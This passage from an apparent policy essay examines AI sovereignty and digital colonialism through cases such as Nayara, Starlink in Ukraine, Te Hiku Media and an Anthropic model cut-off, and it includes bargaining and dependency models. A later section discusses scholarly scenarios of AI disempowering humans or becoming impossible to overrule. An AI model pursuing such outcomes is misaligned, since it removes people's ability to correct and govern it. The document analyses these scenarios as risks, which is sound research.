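Yadav argues mainly that India should rely on its importance as a customer. The country is the largest market for AI users and developers outside the United States and China, and one survey found that 41 percent of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 19 percent of Americans. No global AI company wants to lose so many customers. Yadav also thinks that spending heavily on a frontier model would take money away from things India does well, such as building cheap and useful applications.

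The Nayara case partly supports this argument, since Microsoft restored the refiner's email after talks and a lawsuit in a market it would be reluctant to leave. The June shutdown is harder to reconcile with it, because Anthropic cut off Indian users within hours when the US government told it to, even though India was its second-largest market. India's large market gives it influence over companies that want its business, but much less over a foreign government worried about security.

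The loss of foreign business gave Anthropic one reason to negotiate, so the market may have helped to shorten the shutdown, though the known settlement was about safeguards. A smaller country such as Senegal would have had less bargaining power, because it cannot threaten an American company with the loss of hundreds of millions of users.

Yadav also wants India to buy from several countries, use open-source tools and continue to subsidise local models. This makes the argument more persuasive, because a customer that can leave has more bargaining power. Yadav quotes Saket Dandotia, an Indian entrepreneur whose business the June order affected, who says diversification "buys time, but it does not buy independence". But a hospital that needs two weeks to test a replacement may need time more urgently than independence.

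### Where the world's AI computing is

India has more computing than most countries. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins counted the "cloud regions", or clusters of linked data centres, that six American and Chinese companies offered to customers in October 2023. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 in 30 countries offered GPUs. China had 27 of the GPU regions and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the other 28 countries combined.

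The researchers then sorted the countries by the chips available in each. They treated Nvidia's A100 and H100 as suitable for training models, and the older V100, from 2017, as more useful for running trained models.

| Group | Countries | What the cloud regions offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute North | The United States, China and 15 others | Chips suitable for training models |
| Compute South | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa | Only older chips, better suited to running models |
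| Compute Desert | All the rest | No GPUs from these six companies |

India was the only one of the 15 others in the Global South, and just one of its nine regions had A100s.

Cloud companies concentrate their best chips in a few places partly because AI training doesn't have to happen near the developer. A developer in Nairobi can send a training job to Oregon and wait for the result. A voice assistant has to run closer to its users because they would notice the delay. US export controls also keep the best chips out of China's cloud regions.

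The census recorded which types of chip each region offered but not how many, and it left out private clusters and Google's own AI chips. It is also three years old, and the UAE, which was in the Compute Desert in 2023, has since become the site of the Stargate project.

A later count by the same team, covering nine cloud companies, found AI data centres in only 32 countries. American companies ran 87 of these centres, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. African businesses and researchers have often had to use clouds in Europe or the United States. Daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa make it harder to build locally, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026).

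The original census also counted a foreign company's servers in India towards India's total, although Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge that such a company must obey its home country's laws too. The IndiaAI Mission pays Indian companies to run the chips, which adds a degree of domestic control that the census couldn't measure.

### Copying an open-weight model

A country that can't train a good model can download one. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the weights of many strong models, and American companies including Nvidia publish some. Once a ministry has a copy on its own machines, neither the developer nor the developer's government can take it back. The same is true of the free software in Kerala's schools.

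Running a copy locally also keeps users' questions inside the country. South Korea's data protection authority investigated DeepSeek for sending Korean users' data overseas. A Korean company that ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers would not have to send DeepSeek any data. The company would still have to check the model for political bias, because its answers depend partly on how the developer trained it.

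The copy needs suitable hardware. Each parameter usually takes two bytes of memory, so a 105-billion-parameter model, the size of Sarvam's larger one, needs about 210 gigabytes just to load. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model would need at least three, and more to serve many people at once. Engineers can compress the weights to half their size, often with a small loss of quality.

A downloaded model also stops improving unless somebody works on it. Local engineers can adapt it to their own languages and laws, but a much better version will usually have to come from the original developer, who may decide not to publish it. A two-year-old model may be adequate for sorting pension applications, for example, but inadequate for defending a bank against attackers who use the newest models.

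Open weights are therefore most useful as a fallback. A tax office that normally uses an American model could keep a tested open-weight model on local servers. If the American model became unavailable, the office would get worse answers for a while but could move its work in days instead of months. It would have to buy the servers and test the model beforehand, and poorer countries would struggle to pay for capacity they rarely use. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries pool a minimal amount of computing for this reason, arguing that powerful suppliers can easily disregard rules if countries have no fallback.

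### Buying sovereignty as a package

Foreign companies also sell complete systems as "sovereign AI". *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) examines what five American companies provide. It concludes that the packages give customers more control over data and daily operation but often change the form of their dependence on the sellers instead of ending it.

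Nvidia sells "AI factories", ready-made data centres that it says it can install in as little as 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found them operating or planned in 25 countries. A national telecoms company often runs the site, so data can stay in the country. The buyer still needs Nvidia for new chips, and moving to another maker's chips could require rewriting a lot of software. The US government also has power over the supply, and its export controls delayed the Nvidia chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

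OpenAI for Countries offers governments access to a model instead of ownership. They can have OpenAI's models adapted to local languages and can store data in their own country. About half of the 18 initiatives that Meinhardt and colleagues found involve building data centres under the Stargate name. But customers can't inspect or modify the underlying models, and OpenAI has said it does not aim to help countries own their models. OpenAI can also shelve a project for its own reasons, as it did with Stargate UK.

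The US government promotes such sales through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. The order invites groups of companies to propose packages that include chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. The companies must specify who will build, own and operate the data centres, so a buyer could negotiate to own its site. They must also comply with US export controls and end-user policies, which the seller cannot waive for a buyer.

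| Option | What the country can control | What others still control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight model on local machines | Its copy, its data and any changes it makes | Later versions and the supply of chips |
| Nvidia AI factory | The site, daily operation and data | New chips and much of the software |
| OpenAI for Countries | Where data is stored and some local adaptation | The model, its updates and continued access |
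| US export programme | Whatever share of the site it negotiates | Export permission and rules on who may use the system |

Some customers also give AI companies data. Meinhardt and colleagues say that Iceland gave OpenAI high-quality language data in exchange for access. The exchange may help Icelandic survive in a digital world dominated by English, which is a good reason to make it. But it is difficult to remove data from a model that has already learned from it.

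Yew and colleagues compare these packages to the concessions through which Western companies once controlled Middle Eastern oil. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the AI companies are selling a resource, whereas the oil companies were buying one. It is still useful because it draws attention to the terms of the contract. They recommend measuring how much technology the seller transfers, since a country may host a data centre for years without learning to run it alone.

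Brookings (2026) argues for "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies its dependencies at every layer, finds several suppliers and insists on systems it can move elsewhere. Kostis, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Digital Sovereignty*, define sovereignty partly as the practical ability to leave a harmful dependency. By that definition, a foreign-built data centre can increase sovereignty if its owner can run another model on it. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that the Stargate sites are likely to run only OpenAI's models.

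### Te Hiku Media and its language data

Communities have asked for control over data independently of any state. Yew and colleagues trace one example to 1998, when Indigenous nations in Canada began asserting rights over information about their peoples. This led to the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand owned by five Māori iwi (tribes), applied a similar idea to speech recognition.

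Te Hiku had decades of recordings in te reo Māori, many of elders who had grown up speaking the language. It wanted to make the archive searchable, but transcribing it by hand was slow. In 2018 it asked people to read sentences aloud through a website, which gave it recordings with matching text. About 2,500 people contributed 310 hours of speech in ten days. A foreign company probably could not have persuaded so many people to help so quickly.

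The first system trained on these recordings was about 86 percent accurate. Nvidia, whose software and chips Te Hiku later used, reports 92 percent accuracy for te reo and 82 percent for speech that mixes it with English. If accuracy is measured by word, the transcript of a ten-minute, 1,200-word interview in te reo would contain about 96 mistakes. That is good enough for finding a story in an archive, but somebody should correct the transcript before publishing it.

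In 2019 the New Zealand government awarded Te Hiku NZ$13 million over seven years for a wider language technology project, Papa Reo. The grant was less than a hundredth of the IndiaAI Mission's budget, but it doesn't show what the first speech recogniser cost, because Te Hiku had already built that with a great deal of unpaid help. Comparing the budgets also makes Te Hiku look more economical than it was, because recognising speech in one language is a much smaller task than building a general model.

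Te Hiku wrote a licence for the recordings instead of publishing them for anyone to use. The licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori principle of guardianship, under which Te Hiku looks after the data without claiming to own it. Organisations that want access must respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers agreed to and return any benefits to Māori. Te Hiku can refuse a company before sharing any data with it, which gives the community a say that Worldcoin's users in Kenya lacked.

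Te Hiku still relied on outsiders for the other parts. It built its first system with DeepSpeech, free software from Mozilla, and later moved to Nvidia's tools. If Nvidia stopped supporting Te Hiku, the broadcaster would keep its recordings and could train another system on them.

The licence does not bind anyone who gets Māori speech elsewhere. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model partly on 1,381 hours of Māori-language audio from the web, more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded. Te Hiku criticised this as another case of colonisation. OpenAI published Whisper's weights, so people can keep using their copies of the model whatever OpenAI later decides, and Māori speakers have no practical way to withdraw their voices from those copies.

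## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Anyone who has copied a free program or a published AI model keeps that copy. In most of the known cases, users had no copy, and somebody else could end their access.

| Case | Owner | What the owner gets | Who can withdraw it | Notice | Replacement time | Users' say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South African schools | Microsoft | Future customers and fees | Microsoft, or the US government by order | Years for installed programs, perhaps none for online accounts | Two to four years, judging by Kerala | Very little |
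| Kerala's schools | The state, for its own copies | Control over when to change | Only the state | Up to the state | None needed while the copies run | A union campaign and elections |
| Free Basics | Facebook | New users, and data on the sites they visit | Facebook, a mobile operator or a government | In India, none for new offers and up to six months for existing ones | Minutes for people who can buy data, no known limit for others | A public consultation in India |
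| Worldcoin in Kenya | Tools for Humanity | Iris data and members | The company or Kenya's government | Apparently none | None needed, since Kenya had identity cards | A lawsuit by Kenyan organisations |
| Nayara Energy | Microsoft | Fees | Microsoft, under pressure from sanctions | None, according to Nayara | Days for new mailboxes, unknown for stored files | A lawsuit in Delhi |
| Starlink in Ukraine | SpaceX | Fees, partly from the Pentagon and Poland | SpaceX, and perhaps the US government | None | Months at least | Political pressure through allies |
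| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Fees, and Fable customers' data for 30 days | Anthropic, or the US government by order | Hours at most | Minutes for a person, weeks for some companies | None abroad, a lawsuit in the United States |

Paying for a service did not guarantee a warning before it was cut off. Nayara, Ukraine's army and Anthropic's customers all lost a service within hours or without notice, although somebody was paying for each service in 2025 and 2026. Fees give an owner a reason to keep serving its customers, but Microsoft and Anthropic both stopped quickly when continuing risked breaking the law.

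In some cases the users' own government, rather than a foreigner, stopped the service. India banned Free Basics and Kenya suspended Worldcoin to protect their citizens. Egypt also stopped Free Basics, reportedly because Facebook wouldn't help it spy on people. A government's power to shut out a foreign service can therefore protect users or harm them.

Replacement times vary more than anything else in the table, from minutes to years. Two theories of power between states help explain why replacement times matter so much.

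### Hirschman on interrupting trade

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives a state power because the state can interrupt it. The harder it would be for a trading partner to replace the lost trade, the more power the state has.

Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up 1 percent of the neighbour's imports. If the neighbour closed the border, the small country would find it much harder to replace the lost trade. The neighbour may never need to make a threat, because the small country's exporters will urge their government to avoid a quarrel. Hirschman called this the "influence effect". According to the economist Barry Eichengreen, other scholars almost entirely ignored Hirschman's book when it appeared, but it has since become a founding text of "geoeconomics".

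Hirschman's theory, which compares what each side would lose if trade were interrupted, fits the Nayara case well. The refiner ran its offices on Microsoft's software, and Microsoft could easily do without one customer. The theory fits the June 2026 order less well, because the US government gave the order but Anthropic lost the business. A government that can pass the loss on to a company loses less by interrupting a service than one would expect from the trade figures.

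The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions by measuring how much power countries can gain from threatening to disrupt trade. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that they found China had outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States had less influence than the size of its economy would suggest. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where every foreign owner is at least partly American, so power over digital services must depend on something besides the amount of trade.

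### Farrell and Newman on hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains this dependence by the shape of networks. Companies prefer to connect where many others already have, because it is cheaper and more useful. Over time, most traffic passes through a few hubs, which become hard to leave because anyone who leaves has to persuade others to come too. SWIFT, the Belgian bank messaging company, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

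A state can use a hub in two ways. It can collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", after a prison designed so that a few guards could watch every prisoner. It can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Both require legal or physical authority over the hub and suitable laws and agencies at home.

In 2012 SWIFT expelled Iranian banks under pressure from the European Union and the United States. Farrell and Newman doubt that either could easily have forced the expulsion alone. More than three years later, Iran's foreign minister still treated ending the ban as a top priority in talks over the country's nuclear programme.

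In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States could watch the world through its internet companies but lacked the institutions to make those companies cut other countries off. American governments had also seen an open internet as good for business and democracy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two AI models with a kind of letter it had previously used for chips. This is consistent with their theory, because Farrell and Newman had allowed that a state's institutions may change when it perceives a new threat. But it means a government's past restraint is poor evidence of what it will do later.

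The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares American control over such models to Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz, a chokepoint that a state can open or close at will. The comparison is too strong for Fable 5 alone and better suited to American frontier models as a group. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors, and Farrell and Newman say that a market with many suppliers, such as oil, has no single point of control.

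Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Adding more American models would not help Canada if a US order covered them all.

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as networks developed more hubs. The supply chain behind AI models offers some support for this. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* points out that Anthropic's models depend on chip factories in Taiwan and on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States therefore has dependencies of its own, but they don't help a clinic that has just lost access to an American model.

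Both theories are mainly about states, so Musk's reported order to cut Starlink coverage in 2022 doesn't fit them easily. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea more broadly, as any actor's ability to exploit its position in a network for a bargaining advantage. That could include the owner of a satellite company. But the soldiers lost their connection even though Musk apparently wanted to avoid a nuclear war rather than extract anything from Ukraine, so a cut-off can harm users even when nobody is trying to coerce them.

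### When a user is dependent

Hirschman's point about replacement can be turned into a test. A society is dependent on a supplier for a function when its replacement time exceeds the time it can manage without that function. If R is the replacement time and M is the time it can manage, it is dependent when R > M. Notice, N, lets it start early, so the time it would spend in real trouble is:

shortfall = R − N − M

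If the result is zero or less, the society gets through.

#### Illustration: a hospital that can run on paper

A hypothetical hospital keeps its patient records on a foreign company's system. Its staff can work safely on paper for 14 days, but changing supplier takes 90. If the system disappeared without warning, the hospital would have 76 days when staff could not work safely. Sixty days' notice would cut that to 16 days, and 76 days' notice would eliminate it.

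The hospital could also end its dependence by keeping a tested backup that it could bring into service in 10 days, even if it went on using the foreign system every day. Such protection costs money. Local AI services, for example, can cost 10 to 30 percent more, according to an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey cited in The Daily Star. For a hospital spending $1 million a year on AI, that would add $100,000 to $300,000.

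The actual harm also depends on how long the cut-off lasts. The hospital would cope if the system came back after 8 days, but would have four bad days if it came back after 18, roughly as Fable 5 did. Its managers wouldn't know on the first day how long the cut-off would last, and by the thirteenth they might accept almost any terms. The owner, or a government behind it, can therefore gain a great deal of power from a cut-off much shorter than 90 days.

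### Applying the test

Nayara's cut-off seems to have lasted about eight days. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* cites sources who told Reuters that it began on a Tuesday, apparently 22 July 2025. Microsoft had restored the service by 30 July. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* says the cut-off began on a Monday. If that means 28 July, Nayara would have had only hours to prepare its petition and get it before a judge, so the earlier date is more likely.

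Once the service was back, Nayara said there had been "no disruption to business continuity". That phrase may describe only the restoration, but it makes it hard to argue that eight days without the service did serious damage. The test also gives different results for different functions. Nayara hardly depended on Microsoft for messaging, but it probably did for its stored files.

Ukraine's air defence clearly depends on Starlink, because an interceptor crew can manage without a connection for perhaps a few seconds and another network would take months to install. Kerala's schools are in the opposite position, because their programs would keep running if every outside supplier disappeared. South Africa's schools could also keep using the programs already on their machines, so they depend less on the suppliers of those programs than the years needed to switch would suggest. Nobody seems to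 have been dependent on Fable 5 after three days.

The test is only as reliable as its estimate of how long people can manage without the system, and that estimate is partly a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. A hospital might keep running on paper for two weeks by cancelling operations, but its patients might not consider that acceptable. The time it can manage may also shorten without anyone noticing, as staff who remember the paper system retire. To get a reliable figure, a hospital would have to switch the system off for a day and observe the effects.

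### Taking value, shaping lives and cutting people off

In the 2021 essay, Kwet writes that classic colonialism depended on owning territory and infrastructure, extracting labour, knowledge and goods, and exercising state power. The cases suggest that the modern equivalents involve three distinct forms of control, though critics of digital colonialism often treat them as one. These are taking value from people, shaping how they live, and being able to cut them off.

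Every foreign owner in the table took some value, but that is not always grounds for complaint. Nayara paid for office software and had access to it most of the time. The complaint is stronger against Worldcoin, which collected iris data without valid consent, and against Free Basics, whose users could hardly have known how much Facebook could see.

Some of Kwet's best evidence of value taken concerns people who aren't users, so longer notice of cut-offs wouldn't help them. Over 70 percent of cobalt, a metal used in phone and laptop batteries, comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and families there have sued American technology companies over child labour in the mines. Kwet also reports that people in India who remove disturbing posts for a social media company can earn as little as $3,500 a year, up from $1,400.

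Free Basics is the clearest case of shaping how people live, because Facebook's rules affected which sites its users could read and how publishers wrote for those users. Microsoft shaped what South African pupils and teachers learned to use. Worldcoin had little such effect in Kenya, where the World ID was still new. Nayara's case involves almost none of this control, since Microsoft didn't try to change how the refinery worked.

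The power to cut people off is clearest in the cases of Nayara, Ukraine and the Anthropic models. Free Basics users who couldn't afford data were also vulnerable to it. If Worldcoin left Kenya, only people hoping for more tokens would lose much.

Since a company can have one of these powers without the others, a remedy for one may do nothing about the rest. Kenya's data protection law led to the deletion of the iris scans, but no privacy law would have kept Nayara's email running. Nayara would have benefited from a second email supplier, whereas a second company scanning irises in Kenya would only have created another copy of people's biometric data.

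An owner can also keep a service running but make it worse. Ukraine's interceptors lost their connection above a certain speed, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back before most others. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the US government will go further and let different countries have different versions of the same American models. A country with a weaker version would have no outage to report and might not know which capabilities its version lacked.

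### Who decided and who could object

Microsoft suspended Nayara without any known order, Anthropic obeyed a direct one, and Musk reportedly acted alone over Starlink in 2022. These differences affect what users can do in response. When a company is being cautious about a general rule, as Christakis thinks Microsoft was, a lawsuit or a clarification may change its mind. Anthropic disagreed with its order and wanted the customers back, so there was little point in pressuring it. In the Starlink case, Ukraine had to find out who had made the decision before it could object to the right person.

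Courts helped when they had authority over the owner and could act in time. After Microsoft restored the service, Nayara thanked the Delhi High Court for its "prompt intervention", according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). The judge had only asked Microsoft to respond, so the prospect of a ruling may have been enough. Kenya's High Court ruled against Worldcoin's owner, but only four years after the scanning began. Ukraine had no Starshield contract of its own to enforce in court, and no foreign court could have lifted the order to Anthropic.

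How much people lost depended more on whether they had another provider than on the courts. Anthropic's customers could use other models that same evening, and Nayara found another email provider. Ukraine suffered most because it had no equivalent satellite network to switch to, even though the speed limits of October 2026 lasted 11 days and Fable 5 was unavailable for 18.

### Evidence against the critics

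Kwet warns that digital colonialism could become as far-reaching a threat to the Global South as classic colonialism was. The recent cut-offs were far more limited. Nayara lost its software for about a week and Anthropic's customers lost a new model for less than three weeks, and there is no good evidence of lasting damage in either case. These cases became known because something went wrong. Far more schools, refineries and ministries use foreign software every day without losing it, which is consistent with Christakis's view that such cut-offs are rare.

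The short cut-offs are only moderately reassuring. Iran's banks lost access to SWIFT for years, and Anthropic's customers suffered little disruption mainly because the model was three days old.

Poorer countries have also refused foreign technology more often than the theory predicts. Kerala replaced Microsoft's programs, India banned Free Basics, and Kenya made Worldcoin delete its scans. South Africa has kept Starlink out under its ownership law. Colonised peoples could rarely refuse. Still, India acted before many people relied on Free Basics, Kerala switched while Microsoft's programs still worked, and Kenya gave up something it hardly needed. None of these governments had to refuse a service that its hospitals or army could not do without.

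Both services also improved access. Free Basics brought some people online for the first time, and Starlink helped Ukraine's government survive an invasion. Critics can reasonably argue that the benefits of Free Basics might have come on better terms, because mobile operators could have given away a little data for any site instead. That argument is weaker for Starlink, because Ukraine needed satellites within days in February 2022 and nobody else had a comparable network to offer.

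## Whether many societies on one AI would be in the same position

When Nayara Energy lost its email in 2025, its refinery could keep running and a court in Delhi could hear its complaint. If a single AI ran the refinery, the court and most other institutions in India and many other countries, people would have far less to fall back on if they lost access to it. Each society might still keep its own language, religion and laws. It is harder to say whether each would also govern itself, because no society has yet depended on one system for so much.

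### Who makes the claim

In the works that set out their theories, neither Kwet nor Couldry and Mejias argue that societies sharing one AI would become colonies of whoever controlled it. Kwet writes that the dominant powers use their control of the "means of computation" to keep the Global South in "permanent dependency", but many companies supply those means. Couldry and Mejias write that data colonialism imposes a "very singular vision" of what counts as knowledge. Rival companies can share a vision, so theirs isn't a claim about a single AI either.

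Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, come closest to making the claim about today's AI. They argue that "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier", and cite an index in which the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all fifty top-ranked models. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a more distant possibility, a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human in most fields) that governs above ordinary legislatures. It concludes that people could lose the practical ability to overrule such an AI even if they kept the legal right.

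Other writers worry more about uniformity than about control. In *The Stack* (2016), Benjamin Bratton describes the world's computing as an accidental structure of six layers, from the earth's minerals and energy up to the individual user. In his view, this structure has begun to govern people across national borders. He also describes clashes between rivals, such as Google and the Chinese state, so the book doesn't forecast a single owner.

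The philosopher Yuk Hui argues that technologies carry a culture's ideas of moral and cosmic order, and that modernisation has pushed every culture onto the same technological path. Hui calls for "technodiversity", in which different cultures develop different technologies. The anthropologist Arturo Escobar uses the term "pluriverse" for what the Zapatista movement in Mexico calls a world where many worlds fit. In *Decolonial AI*, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac ask AI developers to learn from the people their systems affect. All these concerns could arise even with a hundred separate owners, if they built similar systems.

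The full claim about control therefore has to combine several writers' ideas. It has four steps:

1. Whoever controls something that others need and can't replace can set the terms on which they use it.
2. Having different laws and customs doesn't change who controls it.
3. One AI that ran every institution would be harder to replace than anything societies have depended on so far.
4. Those different laws and customs would therefore last only as long as the controller allowed.

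### When control gives power over terms

The United Arab Emirates has already accepted terms of this kind. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it agreed to American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus. It would have had less reason to agree if it could have bought equivalent chips elsewhere.

A city can't quickly replace its water company, but the company can't charge whatever it likes if a regulator sets the price. Whoever controls something irreplaceable can do as they like only if nobody can overrule them. Microsoft, SpaceX and Anthropic all answer to American courts and regulators, and they need customers. This gives their foreign users some protection, although those users have no vote in how the American government uses its power over the companies.

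Users may also distrust a controller that has treated them well. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the possibility of being cut off was enough to make Europe fund Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Galileo didn't offer its first services until 2016, so even rich allies of the United States, who had a working GPS signal throughout, needed many years to build an alternative.

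### Different laws on the same system

A country's laws can restrain a foreign controller that has staff, money or machines within reach of its courts, but they don't give the society control of the AI. Kenya's High Court, for example, made Worldcoin's owner delete its iris scans. The court could not have made a foreign company keep running a service it had decided to end.

The AI could also change a society's laws and customs, so it may be too simple to picture them as resting on top of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. If thirty parliaments asked the same AI those questions, their laws could grow more alike without anybody ordering it.

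Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible fate of human culture to that of Indigenous cultures in North America today. Many Indigenous artists use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences than before, yet their cultures have little influence within the states around them. A society on a shared AI could likewise have a flourishing literature and its own family law while the AI decided its energy and defence policy and who could borrow money, leaving its members little say over how they lived.

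Societies that share one AI could remain different. A single AI could teach in thousands of languages and draft contracts under customary law at almost no cost, which no publisher or law firm does now. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton, a world order with one agency at the top, might deliberately maintain different societies to protect against failing everywhere at once. That variety would be real but would depend on the singleton's policy.

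### How hard one AI would be to replace

The cost of competing with the best models is rising fast. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

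However, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, so matching a two-year-old model takes about an eighth of the computing it once did. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. Such a model would be good enough for many purposes.

General AI may be easier to replace than older software. A school that left Microsoft had to convert files and retrain teachers, whereas many people who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 only had to choose another model from a menu. A capable AI could also do much of the conversion and testing itself. But if every court, clinic and ministry used the same AI and no capable rival remained, officials who wanted to leave would have nothing to switch to, and might need the old AI's help to plan the move.

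A society that had run on AI for thirty years would also have lost many of the skills needed to work without it. Few of its judges would ever have decided a case unaided, and few of its engineers could balance an electricity grid by hand. Replacing the AI would take years, but the society could manage without it for perhaps a few hours. Ukraine's army depends on Starlink in a similar way, but the country's schools and courts keep running when the satellite links fail.

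How much this matters depends on who runs the AI. A company that answers every society's questions on its own servers can cut any of them off. If each society instead runs its own copy of the same model, nobody can withdraw the copies, though they will all share the same flaws. Things people can copy are hard to control, as the American government found in the 1990s when it restricted exports of strong encryption software. The knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source programs, and the government largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000.

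Copying a frontier AI takes more equipment than copying an encryption program. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which it recommends running on at least 64 AI chips. British and American government testers had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. A society that fell back on Kimi K3 would still have an AI, though one noticeably worse at this kind of task.

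The fallback also has political risks. Reports that the US government might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models led American technology companies to protest that same month. Because a government can close a download site as easily as a company can close an account, Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep their own copies of the weights and enough computing power to run them.

Today's evidence does not support the claim that one AI would be uniquely hard to replace. It would do so only if the AI had no close rival and nobody else held a usable copy, and neither is true now.

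### Illustration: bargaining over an AI service

A simple hypothetical bargain shows why the fallback matters so much. Suppose an AI service is worth 100 a year to a society, and its next best option is worth *o*. The society's data and market are worth *b* to the owner, which for simplicity has no costs. At a price *p*, the society gains 100 − *p* − *o* compared with its fallback, and the owner gains *p* + *b*. If the two sides split the gains equally, then:

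100 − *p* − *o* = *p* + *b*

*p* = (100 − *o* − *b*) / 2

| The society's position | *o* | *b* | Price | Value left to the society | Value to the owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good fallback, useful data and market | 85 | 20 | −2.5 | 102.5 | 17.5 |
| Poor fallback, useful data and market | 40 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Poor fallback, nothing the owner wants | 40 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 30 |

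A negative price means the owner subsidises the service to win the customer, much as Microsoft gave its software to South African schools. If the fallback drops from 85 to 40, because a rival closes or people forget how to work without the AI, the price rises from −2.5 to 20 even though the service hasn't improved. The owner could take the difference in money or in obligations, such as a promise not to buy from a competitor.

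The illustration assumes an equal split. An owner that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer could charge a society with a fallback of 40 as much as 60. The illustration also treats the society as a single customer, but in practice a government does the bargaining. A ruler might accept terms that were terrible for the public if the AI helped the ruler stay in power.

A society with no data or market to offer pays more, but the owner still gets less out of the deal, 30 instead of 40, and so has less reason to serve it. Suppose the owner could earn 70 by using the same computers for something else. With *b* at 20, the two sides could still agree on a price of 55, which would leave each of them 5 better off. With *b* at 0, no price would satisfy both, and the society would be left with its fallback. Having data or a market that the owner wants can therefore help a society keep the service,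 even though it also invites exploitation.

### If the AI needs nobody's labour or data

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on those people. Labour accounts for about 60 percent of American GDP and consumer spending for about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator has to keep the police loyal. If AI did the work and generated most of the tax revenue, governments would lose one of their main reasons to educate people or listen to them.

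The closest comparison is with "rentier states", whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of its army and elite without needing much from the public. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the need for tax revenue that helped create them.

Many countries look after retired people, who can vote and have children and neighbours who care what happens to them. These protections are much weaker across a border. A pensioner in Lagos can't vote for the government that regulates an American AI company. So people who depend on a foreign AI would have more to fear from becoming economically unnecessary than the owner's fellow citizens.

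Users would therefore lose most of their leverage if the AI needed nobody's labour or data, because they couldn't gain much by striking, refusing to share data or taking their business elsewhere. Such an AI would also remove the motive for much of the exploitation that Kwet describes. The company that owned it wouldn't employ people on low wages to remove disturbing posts, and would have no commercial reason to watch its users.

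Other motives would remain. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Settler colonies offer a precedent. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that they wanted the land more than the labour of the people living on it, and so tended to remove them. An owner might also watch people because it saw them as a threat. People who were no longer needed could therefore be safer from exploitation but more exposed to neglect or displacement.

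Some countries would keep more bargaining power than others. Yew and colleagues draw a comparison with oil-producing countries, which eventually took control of an industry that foreign companies had run. Those countries could do so because the oil was in their ground. Singh and Sengupta think no state can fully enclose AI, because today's most advanced models rely on data and supply chains from around the world. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, and Taiwan has chip factories. Most countries have nothing comparable, and even these advantages would fade if an AI could design and build its own supply chain.

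### Whether unused power limits freedom

Suppose the controller of a shared AI never cuts anyone off, charges a fair price and leaves every society's laws alone. On one common view of freedom, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody obstructs them. The societies would have lost no freedom on this view.

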